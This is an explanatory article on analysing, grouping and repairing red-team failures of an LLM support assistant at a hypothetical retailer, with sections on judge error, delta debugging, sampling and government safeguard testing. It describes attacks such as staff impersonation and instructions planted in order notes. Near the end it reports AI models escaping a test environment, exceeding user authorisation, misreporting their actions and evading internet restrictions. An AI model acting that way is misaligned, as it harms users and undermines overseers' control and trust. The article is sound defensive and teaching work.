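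A second judge is cheaper. Suppose the team runs one on the 150 flagged cases, and it has the same error rates as the first but makes unrelated mistakes. If the report includes only the cases both judges flag, it will contain 86 real failures and about 2 false alarms. But judges tend to make the same mistakes. If the second judge repeats half of the first one's false alarms, about 28 false alarms will remain. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the judges agreed almost unanimously on some types of request and were still consistently wrong about them. On responses that all the other judges got wrong, the remaining judge's accuracy fell to as little as 17%. Disagreement between judges may still help the team choose which cases a person should read. For attacks that try many variations, the researchers also recommend collecting several flagged responses to each request instead of stopping at the first.

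Human reviewers make mistakes too. The two experts in *GuidedBench* disagreed on about 46 of the 700 cases (6.6%). After first comparing human labels with their automated checks, Timm and colleagues had people relabel every disputed case without seeing the earlier labels. This can catch reviewers' mistakes, but it requires a second reading of those cases.

A correction can be wrong, so it should not erase the original verdict. The Palo Alto Networks scanner lets a user who corrects a verdict restore the original later. But its table of attacks lists only prompts that produced at least one flagged response, so it leaves out any failure the scanner missed on a prompt with no flagged responses. If the retailer's reviewers corrected all 57 false alarms but found none of the missed failures, the measured success rate would drop from 7.5% to about 4.7%, slightly below the true 5%.

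Palo Alto Networks also uses the corrections as feedback for the judge in future scans of the same target. This could save the retailer from rejecting the same false alarm every month, but it could also cause the judge to repeat a reviewer's mistake. It also makes two scans harder to compare, because a lower success rate might come from a changed judge. The retailer could run the updated judge on the old transcripts to see how much of the drop came from the change in the judge.

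### Testing a diagnosis

Even if everyone agrees on the verdict and the failure reason, the cause still needs a test. The engineer can change one thing in the prompt or the target, send the prompt again, and see whether the assistant still fails. For the boots, she might make 20 attempts with each version:

| Version | Refunds promised |
|---|---|
| Original prompt and target | 12 of 20 |
| Prompt without the mother's death | 11 of 20 |
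| Prompt with boots bought 75 days ago | 1 of 20 |
| Original prompt, Christmas line deleted from the instructions | 1 of 20 |

Removing the bereavement makes almost no difference, so emotional pressure isn't the main cause. The assistant almost never promises refunds when the purchase is outside the 60-day limit, or when the engineer deletes the line that sets that limit. If she had removed the bereavement and the Christmas line together, she would have seen the same improvement but wouldn't have known which change caused it. She should still read the remaining failure in the last row, which could be a false alarm or a sign of another weakness.

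A failure sometimes has more than one cause. The parcel leak required both a lookup tool that didn't check the customer's identity and a model that passed on the result. Adding an identity check to the tool would stop the leak, and having the model always ask the customer to sign in might stop it too. A report that gives only one cause may lead the engineer to overlook the other.

Long attack prompts have too many parts to test by hand, but programmers have automated a similar job for decades with a method called delta debugging. *Probing Model Signal-Awareness via Prediction-Preserving Input Minimization* (2020) traces the method to bug reports for the Mozilla browser, which often came with long web pages full of irrelevant material. Delta debugging software removes parts of the input and checks whether the failure still occurs. It stops when removing any single remaining part would make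 the failure disappear. *Finding Failure Causes through Automated Testing*, an early paper on the method, also applies it to changes in a program's code, much as the engineer tested a line of the assistant's instructions.

*DDOR* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies delta debugging to harmless prompts that a language model wrongly refuses. The software splits a prompt into two blocks of sentences and sends each block alone. If the model still refuses one, the software keeps that block and repeats the process. If the model refuses neither, the software tries smaller cuts, and once only one sentence is left, it removes words. For the question "How do I kill a python process running in the background?", it narrowed the trigger down to "kill", and the model answered when that word was replaced with "terminate". In tests on six models, rewriting only the triggers reduced over-refusal by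 an average of 69%.

The same procedure could shorten a successful attack prompt, since it needs only a test for whether the failure still occurs. But Zhou and colleagues tested it on refusals, and they set the temperature to zero while searching for triggers to make the answers more repeatable, whereas a live assistant's answers vary. If the parcel attack works 40% of the time and the software makes five attempts after each deletion, all five will fail by chance about 8% of the time, making an irrelevant sentence look essential. The judge can also be wrong. If it wrongly flags 3% of harmless replies, then even when a deletion has stopped the failure, there is a 14% chance that it flags at least one of the five replies and the software wrongly keeps the shortened prompt. More attempts would make the software less likely to keep irrelevant sentences but more likely to delete essential ones,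 unless it compared failure rates instead of looking for a single flag.

A shorter prompt can also fail for a different reason than the original. *SEDCoT* (2026), on translating old COBOL programs with language models, warns that delta debugging checks only whether an input still fails, so it can end up with one that triggers another fault. Zhou and colleagues caution that the fragment they find is enough to trigger a refusal but may not be its only root cause. At the retailer, the software might delete the sentence in which the writer claims to be the customer's husband. The assistant might still reveal the pickup point, but because it assumes that the writer is the customer. The shortened prompt would still expose the missing check in the order tool, but it would no longer show that the model gives details to someone who has said he isn't the customer.

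*SEDCoT* deals with this by giving the model the full failing input for the first few rounds of repair and the shortened one only in the last round. A tester who shortens an attack prompt can similarly attach both versions to the report, with the number of failures and attempts for each.

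## How many failures should a report show, and which ones?

Once people have checked the verdicts, the retailer's team has 93 confirmed failures. Suppose this run, unlike the one described earlier, included long conversations and messages in Welsh. The 93 failures come from 60 attack prompts, because some prompts succeeded in more than one of their five attempts. An engineer who read one transcript per prompt, at five minutes each, would need five hours.

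Suppose also that the engineers will eventually trace the 60 prompts to five causes:

| Cause | Attack prompts that worked | Failing cases |
|---|---|---|
| A: the assistant believes customers who claim to be staff | 36 | 58 |
| B: it obeys instructions that someone has typed into the notes on an order | 12 | 18 |
| C: it loses the refund rule in long chats | 6 | 8 |
| D: it doesn't apply the refund rule in Welsh | 4 | 6 |
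| E: the order lookup skips the identity check | 2 | 3 |
| Total | 60 | 93 |

E is the rarest cause and the most serious, because it gives strangers a customer's name and address. One of its two prompts is the husband's question about the parcel. In the other, the writer just gives an order number that isn't his and asks when the order will arrive.

The testers write the report from 93 transcripts with verdicts and failure reasons, without this table. They have to decide which transcripts belong together and which to show.

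### Grouping the failures

The easiest way to shorten the list is to remove duplicates. If a prompt worked in three of five attempts, the report can show it once, marked "3 of 5", which cuts the retailer's list from 93 cases to 60. But the same prompt can produce different violations on different attempts. A stranger who asks for a refund on J. Hale's order might get the refund the first time and her address the second time. A program that compares only the prompts would keep only the first case, so it should also compare the rules broken. The program will also count prompts that differ only by a comma as separate, so attack software that tries hundreds of small variations can fill the list with near-duplicates.

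Merging by attack type deals with those variations. DefectDojo merges garak's results when they share a probe (one of garak's individual attack tests), a target and a detector. The merged finding records the number of results and their highest severity. DefectDojo matches findings across scans by the probe's name and goal and the model's name. It ignores the wording of the prompts because garak samples them differently on each run. This is a sensible way to track whether a model is still vulnerable to a known attack.

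Attack types don't always match causes. The 36 staff claims (cause A) and the husband's question (cause E) all involve impersonation, so merging by attack type could put them in one finding of 37 prompts. That finding would have the severity of the parcel leak and, most likely, a staff claim as its example. The other prompt for cause E involves no pretence, so it would go into a different finding.

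Clustering by text similarity needs no attack labels, which is useful for prompts that people wrote by hand. A model turns each prompt into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. A program then groups prompts with similar numbers. For the retailer, the groups would probably be topics such as late refunds, damaged goods and missing parcels. But a request for a late refund might succeed because the customer claimed to be staff, because the chat was long or because it was in Welsh, so that group could mix causes A, C and D. The prompts for cause B could be split across three groups, because their instructions are in the notes on orders for kettles, coats and garden chairs.

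The number of clusters also depends on the settings and on how many failures there are. *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) clustered the prompts that had worked against one of Meta's Llama models. It found 14 clusters with one setting of its attack software and 24 finer ones with another, which had produced more successful attacks. Each cluster had to contain at least 15 prompts. With that minimum, only cause A of the retailer's five could form its own cluster.

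*ProbeLLM* (2026) treats the number of clusters as a sign of how varied a model's failures are, because models with higher error rates had more clusters (a correlation of 0.864). That may be partly true, but the software also has more failures to divide when a model has a higher error rate, so 24 clusters don't necessarily mean 24 weaknesses.

An engineer would most like the report to group failures by cause. This takes the longest, because someone has to read each transcript and decide what went wrong, and the diagnosis isn't certain until it has been tested. People can also divide the same failures differently. *The Architecture of Errors* (2026) distinguishes between observed errors, the categories researchers sort them into, the underlying faults (which researchers can't observe directly), and the repairs. The categories depend on how finely the researcher divides the errors. One of the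 retailer's testers might combine C and D as "doesn't apply the refund rule", while another might separate people who claim to be managers from people who claim to be drivers.

Combining different causes in one finding usually does more harm than splitting one cause across several. If C and D share a finding and the example is a long chat, the engineer might have the software repeat the refund rule every ten messages and never test the assistant in Welsh. If A is split into managers and drivers, she just has a little more to read. *The Architecture of Errors* points out that a single repair often addresses several categories anyway, and Promptfoo lists all the weaknesses each proposed repair should address.

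### The same problem in ordinary software

Programmers have long faced this problem with fuzzing, in which software feeds a program huge numbers of altered inputs to make it crash. *The Art, Science, and Engineering of Fuzzing* (2018) explains that fuzzing tools remove duplicate crashes so that users can see roughly how many bugs there are and study an example of each.

Klees, Ruef and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Fuzz Testing*, measured how well this works. They fuzzed an old version of cxxfilt, a small tool that makes the names in compiled C++ programs readable. Developers had since fixed most of the bugs, so the researchers built 812 versions of the program from its history and ran all 57,142 crashing inputs on every one. If an input stopped crashing the program after a change, they attributed the crash to the bug that change fixed. They also read the changes and split up one that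 contained several fixes. Apart from about a hundred inputs that they couldn't match to a fix, all the crashes came from nine bugs.

The usual methods gave much higher counts. AFL, a popular fuzzer, counts a crash as new if the program took a step that it hadn't taken in any earlier crash, or skipped a step that it had taken in all of them. By this standard, 57,044 of the crashes were unique, or more than 6,300 for each bug. Stack hashing, which compares the last few function calls before the crash, produced 595 groups, about 66 for each bug.

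Stack hashing also mixed crashes from different bugs in about 16% of its groups. One bug had caused only two crashes, and both were in groups that also contained crashes from other bugs. A tool that kept one crash from each group could have discarded both, leaving developers unaware of that bug.

Three of the nine bugs caused about 98% of the crashes, while the two rarest caused 2 and 10. No single 24-hour run found all nine. Klees and colleagues studied this in only one program and leave open whether the pattern holds for others, although they mention earlier fuzzing studies with similar results. *Revisiting Neural Program Smoothing for Fuzzing* (2023) also warns that AFL counts too many bugs, and uses stack traces to count them instead.

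The most useful idea for the retailer is Klees and colleagues' definition of a bug, under which two crashes have the same bug if a single narrow fix stops both. The fix must be narrow because a filter that blocked every message would stop all 60 attack prompts without showing that they had one cause. *FuzzerAid* (2022) uses developers' fixes in the same way to check its grouping of crashes. After the engineers add an identity check to the order lookup, the test team can rerun all 60 prompts and see which ones no longer work. Each prompt needs several reruns because the assistant's answers vary. The method is less informative if the engineers retrain the model instead, because retraining may change the answers to all 60 prompts at once.

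The groups in the first report are therefore provisional, and the testers should attach the full list of prompts so that someone can regroup them later.

### Five ways to choose examples

Suppose the engineers agree to read five examples, which takes them about 25 minutes. The table compares showing every failure with four ways to choose the five.

| Method | Prompts shown | Causes shown | Does E appear? |
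|---|---|---|---|
| All cases | 60 | 5 | Yes |
| Random sample | 5 | 2.6 on average | 16% of the time |
| Most severe | 5 | Often 1 or 2 | Only if the severity rating reflects the harm |
| Most frequent | 5 | 1 | No |
| One per cause, with counts | 5 | 5 | Yes, if the grouping is right |

A report can show every failed case, as Palo Alto Networks does in its scanner's table of attacks, which readers can sort through by severity and category. A full list hides nothing, and it is useful for repair methods that need more examples than a person would read. But more than half of the retailer's list would be staff claims, and an engineer who had read fifteen of them might stop before reaching the parcel leak.

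*Supporting Industrial Test-Failure Analysis with LLM-Based Systems* (2026) describes how engineers at Westermo, a maker of industrial network equipment, used reports that language models had written about failures in nightly software tests. The engineers found repeated error descriptions unnecessary or confusing. They valued the relevant evidence from the logs, even when they rejected the model's diagnosis.

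A random sample of five will almost always include a staff claim. It has a 69% chance of including cause B, 42% for C, 30% for D and 16% for E, so it includes 2.6 causes on average. The sample misses E if both of E's prompts are among the 55 that the testers didn't pick, which has a probability of 55/60 × 54/59, or 84%. The chance of missing E is still 69% with ten random prompts and 44% with twenty. To have a 95% chance of including E, the testers would have to show 47 of the 60 prompts.

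Choosing the most severe cases makes sense if the severity rating reflects the harm. The model judge gave the parcel leak 0.9, so a list sorted by its scores would put every refund promise that scored 1.0 above it. If a person rates the harm instead, the two prompts for E come first. The other three cases on the list may all share one cause, since failures with the same cause often do similar harm.

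If the testers choose the most frequent kind of failure, all five examples will be staff claims. But frequency in a test partly reflects what the testers tried. *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) analysed a red-teaming challenge in which 51% of the dialogues used impersonation or fictional scenarios. Poisoning attacks, a different family, had the highest success rate, at 17.2%. Suppose the testers claimed to be staff in 200 of the retailer's 400 prompts, and 36 of those worked, a rate of 18%. They asked about someone else's order in only five prompts, and two of those worked, a rate of 40%. Frequency would be a better guide if the failures came from real customers' chats.

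One example per cause shows the engineers everything they need to repair if the testers have grouped the cases correctly. Suppose six of the 36 prompts labelled A work for some other reason. A single example picked at random has a 17% chance of being one of those six. The chance of including at least one rises to 62% with five examples and 88% with ten. The report should therefore show more than one example from a large group. The first could be the prompt that works most reliably, because that makes a repair easier to test, and the testers could pick the others at random.

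### How large does a random sample need to be?

An automated attack can produce thousands of failures, far more than the testers can label by hand. Suppose that a cause accounts for a share *p* of a large pool. One random case misses it with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* random cases all miss it with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance of seeing the cause at least once is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

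For a 95% chance, the sample sizes are:

| Share of failures with this cause | Cases needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 2% | 149 |
| 1% | 299 |

For rare causes, dividing 3 by the share gives nearly the same answer. At five minutes each, 299 cases would take almost 25 hours to read, and the reader would still have to recognise the rare cause when it comes up.

These sample sizes apply to one cause at a time. If a pool had ten causes with a 10% share each, 29 random cases would include all ten only about 59% of the time. The formula also assumes that the pool is much larger than the sample. Cause E accounts for 3.3% of the retailer's 60 prompts, and the formula gives a sample size of 89, which is more than the whole pool. In fact 47 were enough, because in a small pool each case the testers read without finding the cause noticeably raises its share of the cases that remain.

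### What a sample can tell the reader

A random sample is a slow way to find rare causes, but it's the right way to estimate how common something is. Every case has the same chance of selection, so the proportions in the sample tend to resemble those in the pool. If 12 of 20 random prompts are staff claims, staff claims probably make up about 40% to 80% of the prompts that worked.

A hand-picked sample can't support an estimate like that. If the report shows one example per cause, A and E look equally common. If it shows the five worst cases, the assistant looks more dangerous than it usually is. This matters little to an engineer who has to start five repairs, because she needs a good example of each fault more than an accurate picture of the pool. The testers should still tell her how they chose the examples.

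A report should give the number of prompts sent and the number that caused a failure, both overall and for each group. Without these totals, five failures could mean five out of five attempts or five out of ten thousand. *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues, 2025) derives two measures from figures like these. *Coverage* is a group's share of all the errors. The *error ratio* is the number of errors in a group divided by the number of cases in it that the model got right.

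The staff claims have a coverage of 60% and an error ratio of 36 to 164, or 0.22. The questions about other people's orders have a coverage of only 3%, but their error ratio is 2 to 3, or 0.67. Stringham and colleagues singled out groups with a ratio of at least 0.5 in their own analysis, and they advise a lower cutoff where mistakes are dangerous. At the retailer, a cutoff of 0.5 would select the questions about other people's orders but not the staff claims. Two successes in five prompts is weak evidence about the true rate, though, and neither coverage nor the error ratio accounts for how much harm a failure does.

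### The European Union's five samples

A European code sets a minimum for random samples. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) describes the code as a voluntary way for AI developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code's safety chapter applies only to the few companies with the most advanced models, and Anthropic, Google and OpenAI are among those that have signed. A retailer with a support assistant doesn't have to follow it.

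Companies that sign the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) promise to send the EU's AI Office a report on each model it covers. The report must contain "at least five, random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant model evaluation". These samples come from all the runs, including those in which the model behaved well.

Five samples are too few to reveal rare behaviour. If a model does something dangerous in 10% of runs, five random runs have a 41% chance of including it. At 2% the chance is about 10%, and at 1% it's about 5%. A behaviour has to occur in at least 45% of runs to have a 95% chance of appearing in five samples. Of the retailer's 2,000 attempts, 100 really broke a rule, and five random attempts would include no failures 77% of the time.

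But the Code gives a different purpose for the samples, which is to help others interpret the results independently. Five transcripts can show an official what a typical test looks like and whether the scoring makes sense. If half of the runs had ended in an error, five samples would almost certainly include at least one of those runs. Twenty evaluations would provide a hundred samples, and a behaviour that occurred in 2% of runs in every evaluation would have an 87% chance of appearing at least once.

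The Code also addresses rare behaviour more directly by requiring companies to include any run that matters for understanding a risk, and a larger random sample if the AI Office asks for one. The report must also contain all relevant evaluation results, so the official can compare the samples with the totals.

### How many failures can readers use?

There is little direct evidence on how many failures people can use. The closest studies concern ordinary model errors, not attacks, and none varied the number of failures people saw.

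Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, tested whether people can work out a model's weakness from a group of its errors. Fifteen computer science students each looked at 12 groups of 20 photos, with results from a model that detects objects, and described in words where the model did badly. For some groups, the researchers picked photos at random from the model's errors. For the others, they used one of two algorithms, Domino and PlaneSpot, which look for similar photos with many errors. They then tested the descriptions on other photos, and counted a description as correct if the model's accuracy on photos matching it was at least 20 percentage points lower than usual. Of the 180 descriptions, 136 had enough matching photos to check.

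The descriptions were correct 35% of the time with random errors, 49% with PlaneSpot, and 73% with Domino. Only Domino's advantage over random errors was statistically significant. This modestly supports grouping failures before showing them to people, and suggests that the quality of the grouping matters a great deal.

A group that looked consistent could still mislead the students. When a description fitted at least 15 of the 20 photos, it was correct 60% of the time, compared with 61% for all descriptions based on the two algorithms. Johnson and colleagues suspect this is because the algorithms look for errors. A group might contain 18 photos of giraffes behind fences that the model got wrong, even though it got hundreds of similar photos right. The students also disagreed with one another. Three of them saw each group, and for 75% of the groups the algorithms made, at least one wrote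 a different description from the others.

The researchers had limited each group to 20 photos to avoid overloading the students, but several students wanted more. One wanted other photos from the dataset to check whether a description was right. Johnson and colleagues suggest that future tools look for examples that contradict the reader's explanation. The retailer's report could do this by including some attacks that didn't work. An engineer who reads five attacks that succeeded by claiming to be staff may conclude that the claim always works, although the assistant refused 164 of the 200. If she also sees a refusal, she can look for what made the difference.

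Written descriptions of failures can help people too. Stringham and colleagues asked 20 people, mostly doctoral students in language technology and their friends, to predict whether a language model would get exam questions wrong. They then taught the participants descriptions of the model's strengths and weaknesses and asked the same 20 questions again. Eighteen participants improved, but the study had no untaught group for comparison, so some of the gain may have come from seeing the questions twice.

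Results varied by subject, with accuracy rising from 60% to 92% on elementary mathematics but falling from 50% to 8% on machine learning. Where people got worse, they seem to have applied a description to questions it didn't fit. An engineer at the retailer could make the same mistake with a finding such as "fails when customers claim authority", and might apply it to a customer who says she knows her legal rights. An example beside the description would help show what it covers.

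Language models can read far more failures than people can, but they don't always use them well. Stringham and colleagues gave a model all of another model's errors at once and asked it to describe what they had in common. They compared this with a method that first clustered the errors by embedding. Across seven combinations of model and test, the descriptions from the full list matched the known weaknesses better than the clustering method's in five, equally well in one and slightly worse in one. But another method based on embeddings did slightly better than the full list on one set of maths questions, and much worse on health questions. The known weaknesses were topics, such as a type of school maths problem, which are easier to spot than a missing identity check.

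Repairing varied failures seems harder for a model than describing them. *Revisiting LLMs as Context Engineers* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested software in which a language model studies failed attempts at a task, then rewrites its instructions or writes down lessons for next time. The tests covered three small models and five kinds of task, including maths and using apps. The best of this software significantly beat simple prompting in only 5 of the 15 combinations of model and task. The gains tended to be smaller when the failures were more varied (correlation −0.5). Larger and newer models didn't reliably do better.

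The variety of failures depended mainly on the task, so other differences between the tasks could explain part of the relationship, although it remained after the researchers controlled for other factors. They didn't test sorting the failures by cause first. The retailer could easily try this by giving a model the staff claims in one batch and the order notes in another.

For the human readers, the retailer's testers could include in the report one example of each of the five causes, a second random example for A and for B, and, for each cause, a similar attack that the assistant resisted. That makes twelve transcripts, or about an hour of reading. The totals for the run and for each group would go on the first page, and the other 53 prompts that worked would go in an attachment. If the testers sort the findings by harm, the engineers will read about the parcel leak first.

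## What do developers change when they receive a report?

The retailer's engineers have read the twelve transcripts and now have five weaknesses to repair, A to E. For each one, they reproduce the failure, rate its severity, find the team that can fix it and choose a repair. Engineers call this process *triage*.

### Triage

The engineer first sends the attack prompts to the current version of the assistant, since the testers may have attacked an older one. If a prompt no longer causes the failure, she should find out which change fixed it. Otherwise, someone could undo that change and bring the failure back.

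*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) draws on more than 80 testing operations at Microsoft. Traditional security flaws are usually repeatable, explainable and easy to rate. When a prompt gets a harmful answer out of a model, testers often don't know how likely it is to work again, why it worked or which other prompts would work. People may also disagree about whether the answer is harmful. At the retailer, E is the closest to a traditional flaw, because the order tool gives a stranger the address every time.

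Severity depends partly on who can trigger the failure. Bullwinkel and colleagues think harmful content is probably worse when an ordinary user gets it by accident than when an attacker elicits it deliberately. That is a reason to move C up the list, since a customer who has chatted for an hour about a broken kettle could receive an invalid refund promise without trying to trick anyone.

A first rating can also be too low. In July 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025), the testers found two security flaws and at first thought attackers couldn't use them. After further analysis, they built an attack that succeeded about half the time. The attack could have let someone control the agent's computer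 and impersonate the user on other websites.

The retailer's engineers could make the same mistake with B. An instruction hidden in an order's notes could produce a bad refund promise, which seems minor, but it could also tell the assistant to look up other people's orders, which the tool would return because of E. Until someone fixes E, B deserves a higher rating than it would get by itself.

Triage can greatly shorten the list. VentureBeat reported that before ChatGPT Agent's launch, researchers with doctorates relevant to biosafety submitted 110 attack attempts, 16 of which exceeded OpenAI's internal risk thresholds. The other 94 may include attacks that worked but did too little harm to exceed the thresholds.

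The next step is to find the right team, but some findings never reach anyone who can act on them. At Microsoft, the red team only identifies risks, and the product teams develop the fixes. The retailer's chatbot team writes the assistant's instructions, but another team runs the order database and the lookup tool, and its members may never have used the assistant. If E is titled "Chatbot reveals personal data", it will probably go to the chatbot team, who can't change the lookup tool.

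The retailer's engineers settle on these repairs:

| Cause | Repair | Team |
|---|---|---|
| A: believes customers who claim to be staff | A new instruction that nobody in the chat is staff, and a filter that checks refund promises | Chatbot |
| B: obeys instructions in order notes | The order tool stops passing the notes to the model | Order database |
| C: loses the refund rule in long chats | Software repeats the rule every ten messages, and the filter checks refund promises | Chatbot |
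| D: doesn't apply the refund rule in Welsh | The filter checks an English translation of each Welsh reply | Chatbot |
| E: order lookup skips the identity check | The lookup compares the signed-in account with the order's owner | Order database |

### Instructions and filters

System instructions are the easiest thing to change. An engineer can rewrite them in an afternoon, and the new version applies to every later conversation. They are a good place to start when the model had no rule to follow. For example, the retailer's instructions never explained how to recognise a member of staff, so the assistant had to guess.

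But a model doesn't follow its instructions every time. Suppose the new wording cuts the success rate of staff claims from 18% to 2%. Someone who tried 35 such prompts would still have about an even chance of getting a refund promise, if each prompt is an independent try. He may give up before then if all he wants is £40. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe the practical aim of security as making an attack cost more than it's worth to the attacker.

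An input filter checks the customer's message before it reaches the model. It can block wording that has worked before, but the attacker can rephrase the attack or spread it over several messages. The filter also misses cause B unless it checks the results of tool calls, because the instructions in that case reach the model through the order tool rather than the chat.

An output filter checks the assistant's reply before the customer sees it. The retailer could use a second model that compares each reply with the refund policy. This would work whether the assistant had accepted a staff claim or stopped following the rule in a long chat, so it helps with both A and C. It also helps with D if the translation is accurate.

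Filters miss some bad replies and block some harmless ones. Suppose the assistant sends 10,000 replies a day, 20 of which promise a refund outside the policy. A filter that catches 90% of those and wrongly blocks 1% of the rest would stop 18 bad promises and about 100 harmless replies. The retailer might accept that if each blocked reply sends the customer straight to a human agent, but not if the customer just sees an error message.

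### Why E needs a change in the code

Suppose two people type "I'm J. Hale. Where is my parcel?", and only one of them is J. Hale. If the model's only input is the chat, it receives the same text from both, so no wording of the instructions can make it reliably answer one and refuse the other. Refusing both would make the order tool useless. The instructions could require a postcode, but an ex-partner may know it, and a persistent stranger may get the model to skip that check.

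An output filter that checks only the reply has the same problem, because it has no information about who is asking. "Your parcel is at the Mill Road pickup point" is the right answer if J. Hale is asking, but it is a leak if anyone else is.

The website has the signed-in user's account number. In the repaired version, it sends that number straight to the lookup tool, which compares it with the order's owner and returns nothing if they don't match. The number must not come from the model, because an attacker could prompt the model to supply someone else's. The lookup now never gives the model the address on a stranger's order, so no attack prompt can make the model repeat it.

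This fits a rule that Bullwinkel and colleagues propose for any system built on a language model. Under the rule, developers assume that the model will output any private information in its input, and that its output could be anything if the input includes untrusted text. The order notes are therefore a problem too, because anyone who places an order can write them. Taking the notes away from the model removes the path that cause B used. If the assistant needs them, for example to confirm that a parcel should go to a neighbour, the engineers can limit what it's allowed to do after reading them.

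The identity check won't stop a thief who has signed in with J. Hale's password, and it blocks her real husband unless he uses her account. It protects only this tool, so if the retailer later adds one that changes delivery addresses, that tool will need its own check.

Microsoft's testers found a flaw unrelated to the model in an application that used AI to process videos. The application relied on an outdated component, which could have given an attacker access to internal resources. The developers updated the component and moved it to an isolated environment with no network access. The isolation would also limit the damage from any later flaw in the component.

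### Further training

Retraining changes how the model responds, so it can help with weaknesses that appear under many wordings. The retailer rents its model and may not be able to retrain it, but it can send the Welsh failures to the model's developer. Safety training in one language may carry over to others. Microsoft's Phi-3.5 models had safety training only in English, yet Bullwinkel and colleagues found that the models' refusals and resistance to attacks transferred "surprisingly well" to Chinese, Spanish and Dutch. They don't know how far this holds for languages with less training text, such as Welsh.

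Developers often train and test in rounds. Microsoft repeatedly attacked and repaired its Phi-3 models, partly because a repair can introduce new risks. OpenAI credits new training techniques with making GPT-6 Astra much harder to attack than GPT-5.6 Sol, including in longer interactions, where the retailer's cause C appears. The evidence for that claim comes from OpenAI's own tests and the testing programme it runs with outsiders.

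Training can make a leak less likely but can't rule it out. For E, retraining would leave the lookup tool open and rely on the model not to reveal the data it received.

### How Promptfoo ranks the repairs

Some tools now suggest changes. Promptfoo's remediation reports rank proposed actions by impact and effort, and link each one to the failing cases behind it. An action can be a change to the system prompt, the input or output filters, the configuration, or the application's structure. Promptfoo advises customers to start with high-impact, low-effort fixes, make one change at a time, and scan again after each.

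The report also has a "Harden Prompt" button, which uses a model to rewrite the system prompt to address the weaknesses found in the scan. The user reviews the new prompt, tests it against the scan results and copies it into the application. At the retailer, this might produce a sensible rule about staff claims within minutes, but a rewritten prompt can't add the identity check that E needs.

The ranking could mislead the retailer too. A prompt rewrite takes little effort and might address the 36 staff claims, so it would probably rank near the top. The identity check addresses two prompts and requires work from another team. Promptfoo rates each action's impact as high, medium or low but doesn't explain how. If the rating depends heavily on the number of failing cases, E could end up last.

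All of this is the vendor's account of its own product. In March 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it was buying the vendor, Promptfoo, subject to the usual closing conditions. According to its code repository, Promptfoo is now part of OpenAI and the tool will remain open source. A customer who tests an assistant built on an OpenAI model may therefore be using a tool that OpenAI owns.

### Repairs that followed government tests

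Within one business day of the report, OpenAI fixed the two flaws that CAISI had found in ChatGPT Agent. The testers had shown that the attack worked and could tell OpenAI how often it succeeded.

Work with the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) took longer. From May 2025, the institute tested the protections meant to stop people from using ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 to develop biological weapons. It submitted more than a dozen detailed reports. Some led OpenAI to change the product, some to change how it enforced its policies, and others to further train the classifiers that detect dangerous content. OpenAI also corrected settings that had let harmful material through without triggering moderation. The two teams met about once a week, and OpenAI built test configurations based on the institute's findings.

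AISI had much better access than an ordinary attacker. It could read the reasoning of OpenAI's safety monitors, and OpenAI had switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts. This helped AISI find weaknesses faster, but some would have been much harder for a real attacker to find. According to OpenAI, AISI concluded that the safeguards had become substantially stronger. By the end, anyone developing a universal attack would have set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have banned the account.

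Both institutes also tested Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which screen conversations for attempts to get dangerous help from its Claude models. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the company patched one group of weaknesses in early versions and improved its detection of disguised requests in response to the findings. Another attack worked so broadly that Anthropic restructured its safeguards to address the whole class of weakness.

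The redesign suggests that developers should ask whether each finding shows a gap in the rules or a flaw in the system's design. One sentence may be enough to fill a gap such as a missing rule about staff. But a tool that gives private data to anyone who asks is a design flaw, even though only two of the retailer's 60 prompts exposed it.

Anthropic doesn't report how long its repairs took or how often the attacks worked before and after. Both companies chose which examples to publish, so the posts show that detailed reports can lead to quick repairs and to large ones, but not how often this happens. OpenAI now also runs automated attacks on its own products. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes software that uses reinforcement learning to find weaknesses in the company's browser agent so engineers can patch them before attackers use them.

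### Delaying or withdrawing a release

If no repair is ready, a developer can keep the system away from users. The retailer could switch off the order lookup for two days while the database team writes the identity check. Customers would have to check their orders on the website, but the assistant could not give a customer's address to a stranger.

OpenAI did something similar on a much larger scale in the summer of 2026. In August, Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company couldn't rule out "critical" hacking abilities in the model it later released as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI expanded its safety tests and paused internal work that didn't meet stricter security rules. In July, its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers. After that incident, OpenAI stopped some of its training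 for two weeks while it improved the isolation of its systems, expanded monitoring and strengthened its alignment training, which teaches models to act as their developers and users intend. It restarted a large training run on 28 August.

A month later, OpenAI dropped its plan to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October. Internal tests had found that the model sometimes went beyond what a user had authorised without asking, and didn't always accurately report what it had done. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on either point. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* (The Free Press Journal) reports that it also performed worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations,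 but Jain's published remarks don't identify them.

The model had improved in another respect, giving up less easily on difficult tasks. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* describes a trade-off between making a model persistent and keeping it within its limits. An engineer can't resolve this trade-off by adding one more rule, since an assistant that asked permission at every step would be safe but not very useful.

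Withdrawing a release protects the public from a model's failures but doesn't fix them, and the developer's staff may keep using the model. On 20 September, another unreleased OpenAI model got around the restrictions on its internet access during training and reached a public chatbot.

### When a model proposes the repair

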